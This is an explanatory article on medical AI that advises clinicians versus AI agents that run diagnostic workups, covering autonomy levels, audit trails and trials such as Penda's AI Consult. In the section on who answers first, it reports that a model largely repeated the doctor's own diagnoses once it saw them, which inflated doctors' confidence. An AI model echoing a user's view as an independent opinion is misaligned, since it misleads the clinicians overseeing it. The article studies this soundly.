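# Medical AI that advises and medical AI that runs the workup: physician oversight and auditability

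## Advising, proposing and acting: the terms and the levels of autonomy

Medical AI is software that does part of the work of diagnosing and treating patients. For decades nearly all of it gave advice. A clinician entered the facts of a case, the software returned a likely diagnosis, a risk score or a warning, and the clinician decided what to do. Newer systems also interview the patient, choose the next test, draft the orders and, under a programme in the US state of Utah, renew prescriptions. This change affects *physician oversight*, which is a doctor's ability to supervise and correct the system, and *auditability*, which is an outside reviewer's ability to reconstruct a past decision and test what it depended on.

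Suppose a 24-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain that began around the navel and has moved to the lower right. She has vomited once. Appendicitis is the obvious worry, but a pregnancy outside the womb, a twisted ovary or a kidney stone can look much the same. *A hybrid decision support model to discover informative knowledge* reports that about 7% of people have appendicitis at some point in their lives and that the appendix perforates in 17–20% of cases. It adds that the presentation is seldom typical and that patients come to harm while surgeons wait for more evidence.

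The hospital could handle her case in three ways. In the first, a doctor questions and examines her, types the findings into a chatbot and asks what might be causing the pain. The chatbot lists five conditions, and the doctor considers the list and orders a blood count, a pregnancy test and an ultrasound. In the second, an AI agent connected to the hospital's records reads her file and the triage nurse's note and drafts the orders, which wait in a queue until a doctor signs them. In the third, the agent places the orders itself, reads the results as they arrive and adds a CT scan, and the doctor first sees her after the tests are done.

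All three may end in the same diagnosis, but they differ when nobody orders the pregnancy test. In the first case, the doctor forgot it. In the second, the doctor has a chance to catch the omission while reading the draft, though a missing order is probably harder to spot than a wrong one. In the third, the woman may be in the scanner before any doctor has checked the orders.

### The basic terms

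The *workup* is the sequence of questions, examinations and tests that leads to a diagnosis and a plan. During it, the doctor keeps a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the conditions still possible, usually ranked by likelihood. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* describes the ranking as depending on how well the patient's clinical picture matches the disease and how likely the disease is in a patient like this one. Each result reorders the list and so changes which test is worth doing next. The *electronic health record* (EHR) is the hospital software that holds patient data and that clinicians use to order tests and treatments. Software that can read the EHR can inform a doctor, and if it can also write to the EHR, it can set a blood draw or a scan in motion.

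A *large language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of text. It composes an answer by repeating that prediction, usually drawing each fragment at random in proportion to the predicted probabilities. A chatbot lets a user exchange text with such a model. A *clinical agent* runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as an EHR search or a dosage calculator. The model picks a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next step. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) lists the defining features as goal-directed planning, interaction with tools and adaptation to intermediate results, and treats memory as helpful but optional.

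Ardic also classes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not as a capability of the agent. A few months earlier, Dinc and Ardic's *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* had separated the two less firmly, reserving the word "agent" for systems with limited autonomy and explicit clinical approval of high-impact decisions. The later usage is safer to reason with because including approval in the definition implies that a doctor is watching any system called an agent, when this needs to be established for each hospital.

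### Five levels and two boundaries

*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises Sheridan's classification of automation, which has ten levels, from full control by the user to a machine that acts without informing anyone. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical electrical equipment, instead breaks autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. By this breakdown, in the second version of care for the woman with abdominal pain, the agent has generated and selected the tests, and only the release of the orders still needs a doctor.

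*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) proposed a five-level scale for decision support that prepares orders and starts multistep workflows. The table applies the scale to the same patient.

| Level | Name | What the system might do | Who authorises the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the hospital's guideline on suspected appendicitis | The doctor, who decides and orders unaided |
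| A1 | Advisory decision support | Ranks the possible diagnoses and recommends an ultrasound | The doctor, who writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the ultrasound order, ready to send | A doctor, for this order and this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends blood and urine tests for any patient who meets set criteria | The hospital, in advance, for the whole class of cases |
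| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the workup and changes the plan as results arrive | Nobody case by case; the hospital sets the remit |

The chatbot is at A1 and the drafting agent is at A2. The agent that places test orders itself is at least at A3, and at A4 if it may revise the plan as it goes.

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary, because A2 is the first level at which the system prepares something executable. At A1 the doctor has to turn advice into an order, which means deciding which scan to request and what question it should answer. At A2 those answers are already filled in, and accepting them is easiest. This increases the risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Liu and Liu therefore require authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case.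 A doctor who signs forty drafts at the end of a shift without opening them has explicitly authorised them all, but perhaps without being informed about any of them. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) addresses this risk by describing an "AI Resident" that prepares low-risk packages of work for a clinician to review, links each package to its sources, and deliberately slows the clinician down at high-risk points.

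The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. Beyond it, the system acts without anyone approving the particular case at the time. A physician's judgement has already gone into the rule for which cases qualify, much as a standing order lets a nurse draw blood before a doctor arrives. Some arrangements that look like approval also fall beyond the boundary. At level 6 of Sheridan's classification, the user has a fixed time to veto the machine's choice. Silence is not explicit authorisation, so by Liu and Liu's criterion an order that goes out unless a doctor objects within ten minutes belongs at A3.

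The timing of supervision is separate from the level of autonomy. Under *asynchronous oversight*, a physician reviews the case after the AI has finished its part and before the result takes effect. Under *live supervision*, a physician watches the AI work and can stop it. Either arrangement can keep a final decision at A2, but under asynchronous oversight no qualified person reads the interview until it is over.

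### Why a product has no level of its own

Liu and Liu assign a level to a task paired with an action, within the workflow where a hospital uses it. Patient-messaging software shows why. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes inbox tools that sort messages, draft replies and, in some configurations, send them. Changing one setting can move a tool from A2 to A3 without changing its name or underlying model. The level can also vary by patient. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that an algorithm act alone on some cases and support clinicians on the rest, which would put the same system on both sides of the delegation boundary.

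A system's capability does not determine its level of autonomy. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that a highly capable agent may have little authority if a clinician must approve each action. Conversely, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, describe an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease in primary care that followed one fixed path and did no open-ended planning. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on clinical robots, recommends against any single label, arguing that it hides differences between what a machine recommends, what it executes and who can override it. Liu and Liu partly address this objection by also describing each configuration on other dimensions, including how strongly the system influences the decision and how far ahead its actions reach.

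They also suggest two documents. An *automation scope of practice* would record what a system may do and under what conditions, like the rules that define what a nurse or pharmacist may do. An *autonomy safety case* would link each grant of authority to evidence from the place where the system is used and to the risks that remain. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and Jia, 2021) had already connected autonomy levels with safety assurance. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital would withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. For the abdominal pain agent, the scope might permit blood and urine tests in adults and forbid CT scans, and the safety case would have to show how often the agent missed a needed test in that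 department.

Liu and Liu's framework is a proposal. They say that their worked examples do not establish that any system is reliable, and they leave independent evaluators to test whether assessors would agree on a level. They add that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks, and they do not treat A4 as the goal.

### Five properties that people run together

People discussing whether a doctor can trust such a system often conflate several properties, and a system can have one without the others.

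If a doctor gives a chatbot the same findings twice, its answers may differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Repeating the question measures this variation. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) describes cross-checks that sample several answers and treat factual disagreement among them as a sign of fabrication. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since a model can make the same mistake every time. In an agent, variation can also grow during the workup, because a different first test returns different results, which can change the steps that follow.

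*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a program gives each of a hundred patients a 70% probability of appendicitis, about seventy of them should have it. Calibration cannot be judged from a single case, and it does not by itself make a program useful. If 30% of patients with a given complaint have appendicitis, a program that assigns every one of them a 30% probability is perfectly calibrated but no help to a surgeon. Calibration matters most where a hospital relies on *deferral*, the handing of a case to a clinician when the system's confidence falls below a set threshold, because an overconfident system will hand over too few cases.

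A *rationale* is the reasons a system gives for a recommendation or action, and *faithfulness* is how accurately those reasons reflect what produced the output. For example, an agent may recommend a CT scan and cite a patient's raised white cell count. If it would have recommended the scan with a normal count too, the rationale is unfaithful, even if it is medically sound.

*Traceability* means that each step can be followed back to the information and the rule that produced it. Auditability also requires that an outsider be able to reconstruct the decision afterwards and test it. For example, a log might show that a particular version of a model drafted a scan order at 19:40 from three laboratory results. If the vendor has since retired that version, a reviewer can follow the entry but can no longer test whether a different result would have changed the order.

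Dinc and Ardic want audit trails to show which guidelines an agent consulted, which alternatives it rejected, how the patient's details influenced the recommendation, and when human review began. The software around the model can log a guideline lookup or a doctor's signature as an event. But for the influence of the patient's details, the log will often hold only the model's own rationale, which is reliable only to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached the recommendation.

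### Probabilistic systems can leave a trail

A system can deal in probabilities and still leave a trail that people can follow, as MYCIN did. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built it at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on severe infections. It used if-then rules taken from experts, many with a number for how strongly the conclusion followed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces Rule 009. In rough paraphrase, if the organism is Gram-negative (a staining result) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

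The doctor could interrupt and demand an explanation. In a session that Scott and colleagues print, the program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program displayed Rule 037 and the facts it had already established: the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and "facultative" (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection came from outside the hospital, the rule gave 0.8 for one family of bacteria and 0.1 for a particular species outside that family. Typing WHY again displayed the higher-level rule that needed this answer. The command HOW explained how the program had established a fact. For the oxygen finding, it cited Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for the alternative. For the stain, it cited the doctor's answer to question 11.

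The program read these explanations from a "history tree", a record it built during the consultation of every goal pursued, question asked and rule tried, including the failures and the reason for each. It therefore had both graded uncertainty and a complete trail. The explanations were faithful because they showed the steps the program had executed. However, MYCIN's 0.8 measured how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the premise were certain. It was not a calibrated probability, so conclusions rated 0.8 would not necessarily be right eight times in ten.

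True probabilities can be just as open. Hall and Round (1990), in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, recommend Bayes' theorem to doctors because it makes every assumption in a diagnosis explicit. In its simplest form:

odds after a finding = odds before × (frequency of the finding with the disease ÷ frequency without it)

Suppose one in four patients with this kind of pain has appendicitis, odds of 1 to 3, and a certain tenderness occurs in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of the others. Finding the tenderness multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 3, which is a probability of about 57%. A reviewer who doubts the 57% can check the three numbers used to calculate it. If the tenderness occurs in 40% of the others instead of 20%, the probability falls to 40%.

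A second finding multiplies the odds again, but this is correct only if the two findings are independent within each group of patients. If two kinds of tenderness usually occur together, multiplying for both counts nearly the same evidence twice. Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, note that most computer diagnosis assumed independence, and they calculated probabilities without that assumption from hospital records of acute abdominal pain. They could do so because the assumption was explicit. Decision2Care, a much newer system, keeps a whole workup as probabilities that a reviewer can re-run.

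MYCIN's trail could show that Rule 037 had fired, but not why the rule was good medicine. Clancey, who helped design MYCIN's explanations, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules compress an underlying model of disease and can be justified only by appeal to that model. Fan and colleagues call the system's reasoning transparent but brittle, since people had to write and maintain all of its knowledge by hand.

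Language models removed that labour, but they also removed the readable rules. The chatbot uses billions of numerical weights to turn the woman's symptoms into its list, and it has no Rule 037 to print. When an agent is built on such a model, the surrounding software can log every file the agent opened and every order it drafted, but the choice of each step happens inside the model, where there are no readable rules to inspect.

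### What a physician can check

The conclusion is the quickest thing to check. The doctor compares the agent's diagnosis with their own or waits for the surgeon's findings. Most research takes a similar approach. Across 557 studies, Fan and colleagues found that evaluators measured the reliability of the process and the traceability of the evidence less consistently than accuracy on the task. Checking the conclusion works well enough when the doctor gathered the facts, but less well when the system did, because a diagnosis can fit every result on the screen and still be wrong if nobody ordered a crucial test. *From Prediction to Agency* (2026) argues similarly that governance safeguards built on verifying outputs and calibrating confidence do not cover a system that orders laboratory tests or updates records by itself.

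The doctor can also read the stated reasons, confirm that the white cell count was raised and judge whether it justifies a scan. These checks catch invented facts and poor clinical reasoning, but they do not show whether the stated reasons produced the recommendation. Fluent writing is not evidence that they did, since generative AI can produce output that is fluent but incorrect, as Pan and colleagues (2026) warn.

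The remaining element is the path the system took: what it asked, what it looked up, which tests it chose and in what order, and what it knew at each point. American rules focus on a clinician's independent review of the basis for a recommendation, while European rules focus on logging and human oversight. In the case of the woman with abdominal pain, only the path shows that the agent went from a blood count to a CT scan without a pregnancy test. To see this, the doctor needs a record of the steps and time to read it before the scan begins.

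## Models that give the doctor an opinion

At level A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, the doctor questions the patient and orders the tests before asking a model for an opinion. The doctor chose each step of the workup, so nobody has to reconstruct it from a log. The model works from what the doctor typed, and the doctor also has everything they saw and heard in the room. A physician ought to be able to oversee AI most easily at this level. Several trials have measured what clinicians do with the advice.

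### Doctors with and without a chatbot

The early trials used GPT-4, which OpenAI offered in 2023 through its ChatGPT Plus subscription. Their scores are now outdated as a measure of what models can do, but they are still informative about doctors.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 US physicians for *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, including 26 fully trained attendings and 24 residents still in training. All of them could use their usual references, such as Google or the clinical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six *vignettes*, written case summaries that already included the history, examination findings and laboratory results. The vignettes were based on real patients and had never been released publicly, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data.

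For each case, the physicians wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final choice and up to three next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which physicians had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with either a modest benefit or a small loss.

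The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone, three times on each vignette, with a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it, though the confidence interval was wide (2 to 30 points) because there were so few model answers. Physicians with access to GPT-4 also scored well below the model alone.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poorer prompts, clung to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The explanation matters for oversight because better software can fix bad prompting, but if physicians were rejecting correct answers, their power to overrule the model was reducing accuracy. Some critics of mandatory human review make a broader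 version of this argument.

A second trial by much the same team had a different result. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested decisions about what to do next, which often have no single right answer. In one example, a 2 cm nodule turns up by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may suit someone who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans may suit someone with a short life expectancy. The researchers gave 92 physicians five such vignettes, again with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). Those using GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

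The rubrics listed every answer that an expert panel considered reasonable, and few people would think of them all, so these percentages are not pass marks. The graders also took no points off for wrong answers. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the AI group may have gained from longer answers, since chatbots write more than people do. Length could help less in the diagnostic trial, which capped the number of diagnoses and next steps. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another critical review, lists scoring as a possible reason for the contrast, along with the task, the available information and how physicians interacted with the model.

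### Who answers first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to recover the lost advantage by redesigning the conversation between doctor and model. They kept the six diagnostic vignettes and the scoring scheme but gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions. The doctor and the model would each analyse the case, and the model would then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticise each diagnosis and invite discussion.

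Of the 70 doctors, 27 pasted the vignette into the model and read its analysis before writing their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references, then pasted in the vignette with their answers, read the model's response, and kept or revised what they had written. Their first answers were the baseline without AI.

That baseline averaged 75%. Doctors who answered first and then consulted the model averaged 82%, and doctors who saw the model's analysis first averaged 85%. The 3-point gap between these two groups could easily be chance, since the researchers had sized the trial to detect a 10-point gap. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors using it.

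These gains are larger than the 2-point gain in the earlier diagnostic trial, and Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design. That is plausible, but they were comparing separate trials about a year apart, and the participants in their trial had more experience with generative AI.

The order also affected how independent the two opinions were. The model had standing instructions to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's. To check this, the researchers took 29 of the model's analyses from each group, matched by vignette, and compared them with the diagnoses that doctors had written before consulting it. The model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had received only the vignette, and in 48% when the doctor's answers were in the same message. For next steps, complete overlap was 24% and 52%, respectively.

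So the second opinion partly repeated the doctor's own. This is a problem because doctors naturally take agreement as confirmation, and 97% of the doctors in this group said that seeing the tool's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own differential. The software could prevent the repetition by withholding the doctor's answers until the model had produced its list from the vignette alone.

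The model's opinion probably influences the doctor too. Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors who read the model's analysis first anchored on it, as earlier research had found with radiologists. They could not measure this directly because those doctors did not record their own opinion beforehand. Doctors in the other group answered both before and after seeing the analysis, and their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI-first group scored higher, but a reviewer looking into one of its errors could not tell whether the doctor had started with the right answer.

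The model also made plain mistakes. It told one participant that a patient had a fever when the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold, and it withdrew the claim when the participant objected. The participant could catch this error by checking the vignette, without knowing how the model worked. Other faults were harder for a single user to notice. The model sometimes gave different diagnoses to different doctors who entered the same case, and in 10% of doctor-first cases it left out the comparison it was supposed to include.

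### Second opinions on emergency patients

Newer models soon outscored GPT-4. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 series, which dates from late 2024. On the management vignettes from the earlier trial, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 41% for physicians using GPT-4. On the diagnostic vignettes, it scored 97% and GPT-4 scored 92%, a difference that was not significant. o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of 143 published case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a traditional source of hard diagnostic puzzles.

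Experts prepare such cases for teaching, and the record of a real emergency visit is messier. The researchers therefore randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used the text of each patient's record as it stood at triage, when an emergency physician saw the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two attending physicians, o1 and an older model called GPT-4o each wrote a differential diagnosis from that text. Two other attendings scored the lists without knowing their source. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

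The table gives the share of patients for whom each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 led the better physician by 9 patients out of 76. By admission the lead had shrunk to 2, and the differences at that stage were not statistically significant. The model's advantage was greatest at triage, when the least information was available and a doctor might most want a second opinion.

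The people and models all worked from evidence that somebody else had gathered. A record at admission contains answers to the questions a nurse or doctor thought to ask and results of the tests a doctor thought to order. The experiment measured how well each interpreted a workup but could not measure how well each would have conducted one.

The text-only format also meant that the two attendings had only the record, whereas a doctor in the department can see how ill a patient looks and press on the abdomen. Brodeur and colleagues say that they tested text alone and call the experiment a proof of concept. They add that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment now and who can go home. A separate experiment with 18 teaching cases bears on that concern because it counted how many dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses appeared on the first list. o1-preview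 typically included most of them, but not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians did. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, and the version in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman".

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in a press release, since nobody in the experiment made decisions in real time or managed a patient. In the same piece, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the paper does not analyse where the model fails. Its errors might cluster among elderly patients or people who speak little English, and an average would not show that.

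Xing also noted that physicians using GPT-4 scored about as well on management as GPT-4 alone, and suggested that the physicians may have been deferring to it without realising. Similar averages are weak evidence for this, because a group can match the model's average while disagreeing with it on many individual cases. In the diagnostic trial, the physicians did not simply adopt all the model's answers, or they would have scored much higher. Experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong advice test deference more directly.

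### Advice that arrives unasked

A doctor in a busy clinic may never think to ask a model for an opinion. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. In the first version of its AI Consult tool, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised internship and see patients on their own.

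*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which runs in the background. The clinician fills in the electronic record as usual. Each time they finish a key field (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines) and move on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of what should trigger an alert. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. The tool stays at A1 even though it can interrupt, because the clinician can carry on without changing anything.

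Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back in front of the patient was awkward. Checking field by field gives the advice after the clinician has recorded an opinion but before anyone has acted on it.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", logging its alerts without displaying them. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know that the study involved AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table covers the main period, from March onwards. Its error rates are approximate, calculated from the relative reductions and the numbers of visits per error averted that Korom and colleagues report.

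| Type of error | Visits without alerts | Visits with alerts | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Several limitations make these figures somewhat less reliable. The raters saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

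The alerts also did little until Penda's managers stepped in. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the other group.

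Such a campaign helps if the alerts are right. But one clinician complained that the tool showed red when they prescribed injections, even after they had documented that the patient was vomiting everything. The clinician had a good reason to overrule the alert, but a manager counting unresolved alerts would have counted it against them. The raters also found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the last diagnosis alert was green, compared with 46% of those where it was red.

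*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better. The team, which included some of Penda's staff, randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits to develop the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

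Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Reviewers did judge the notes to be better when clinicians had the tool. Those clinicians had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and the increase was similar for an appropriate treatment plan.

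The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

The same researchers asked a panel of Kenyan family physicians to review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Failing to act on good advice was a much more common problem in these clinics than following bad advice. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 634 of those involved advice it had approved, since only 82 alerts fell short of "mostly safe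 and appropriate".

### Oversight when the doctor holds the evidence

The clinicians in these cases chose the questions and tests themselves, and nothing happened to a patient until they authorised it. They could also check the advice by examining the patient, which someone reading only the record cannot do. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She listened to the child's chest, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Because she could examine the child herself, she did not need to know why GPT-4o had produced its advice.

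The advantage shrinks if the doctor enters too little information. Korom and colleagues reviewed 12 safety reports and found three in which AI Consult could not have helped, because nobody had entered the necessary details or the patient had left early. A doctor reading a model's answer therefore has to remember that it may not account for something they know.

Penda's system stores what the clinician had written, the alert, and the final record, so a later reviewer can see whether the clinician changed course after the advice. The shadow-mode logs show what the tool would have advised clinicians who never saw its alerts. The reviewer cannot tell why GPT-4o chose red over yellow, beyond the reason it gave.

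The audit trail is most informative when the doctor records an opinion before seeing the model's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this added little time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the doctor answered first, compared with 631 when the model did. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the difference was about a minute and a half.

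## Models that choose the next question and the next test

In the trials of GPT-4 and AI Consult, a clinician had taken the history and ordered the tests before the model gave advice. A model that runs the workup has to do both itself. It must ask a woman with abdominal pain about her last period before anyone has mentioned pregnancy, choose between a blood test and a scan, and decide when it has enough information to stop. Each choice affects the later ones because the differential diagnosis can't reflect a finding that nobody looked for.

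### Early models were poor at asking

Researchers first measured how well models choose questions by taking written cases and hiding most of the facts. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, CRAFT-MD, which turned 2,000 case summaries into conversations. The model under test had to interview a patient played by another language model. GPT-4 named the right diagnosis in just under half of cases when it had the full written summary and no list of answers to choose from, but in about 26% when it had to interview the simulated patient. It collected the complete relevant history in about 71% of conversations, so missing facts probably explain only part of the drop.

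The *MediQ* benchmark (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) examines how models decide when to stop asking questions. The model starts with a few facts about a patient and at each turn either asks another question or commits to an answer. Simply telling the leading models of the time to ask questions made their answers less accurate. Accuracy improved when the software made them estimate their confidence first and kept them asking while it was low, but they were still less accurate than when they were given the patient's whole file.

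Of these early tests, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a hospital workup. It used the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain who turned out to have one of four conditions, including appendicitis. The models, all built on Meta's Llama 2, read the patient's history and then had to request the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging. They diagnosed less accurately than doctors, often skipped examinations that guidelines require, and misread laboratory values. Changing the order of the same results could also change the diagnosis, which is a particular problem for an agent because it decides the order.

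All these models are now obsolete, but newer models still showed a related weakness in 2026. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who scored them on five areas of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing the differential. A doctor who consults a chatbot about a case file that is already complete may hardly notice this. It matters more when the model chooses the tests, because the early list of possible diagnoses determines which tests seem worth doing.

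### Charging for each test

Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft built *SDBench*, a benchmark for the whole sequence, and published their results in *Science* in October 2026. The benchmark runs as a loop between three roles. The *diagnostic agent*, the system under test, sees a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. The *gatekeeper*, a language model that holds the full case text, releases only what the agent requests. When the agent commits, the *judge* scores its diagnosis against the true one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

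Published cases contain results only for the tests that the original doctors ordered. If the agent requests a different test, the gatekeeper invents a realistic result, because refusing would reveal that the original doctors had not thought the test worthwhile. Some workups therefore include invented evidence. Nobody knows what those tests would have shown in the real patient, so the benchmark is less informative about an agent whose choice of tests differs greatly from the original doctors' choice.

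The benchmark also totals the cost of each workup. Software matches each requested test to a US billing code, looks up a price, and adds a charge for visits. Without this total, an agent could score well by ordering every test. The total does not include other burdens on the patient, such as the radiation from a CT scan, the discomfort of a biopsy, and the days spent waiting for a result.

Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, contrasted this design with the multiple-choice exams on which models now score nearly 100%. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune as *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

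### A panel of five played by one model

Microsoft's own system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is a set of instructions and software that makes one language model play five doctors. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), describes their duties. "Dr. Hypothesis" ranks the three most likely diagnoses and reorders them as results arrive. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would help distinguish between the leading diagnoses. "Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis and points to evidence that does not fit it. A fourth doctor suggests cheaper tests that would be as informative and can veto expensive ones that would add little. The fifth checks that the reasoning is consistent and that the ordered tests have valid names. After each discussion, the system asks a question, orders tests or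 commits to a diagnosis. The panel discusses the case again when results come back, until the system commits to one.

One case from the study involved a patient who had had months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Working alone, GPT-5, OpenAI's model from 2025, concentrated on nerve damage, ordered test after test, and ended with an explanation that combined several causes but missed the real one. With the panel, the system connected the gums and teeth to the patient's gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

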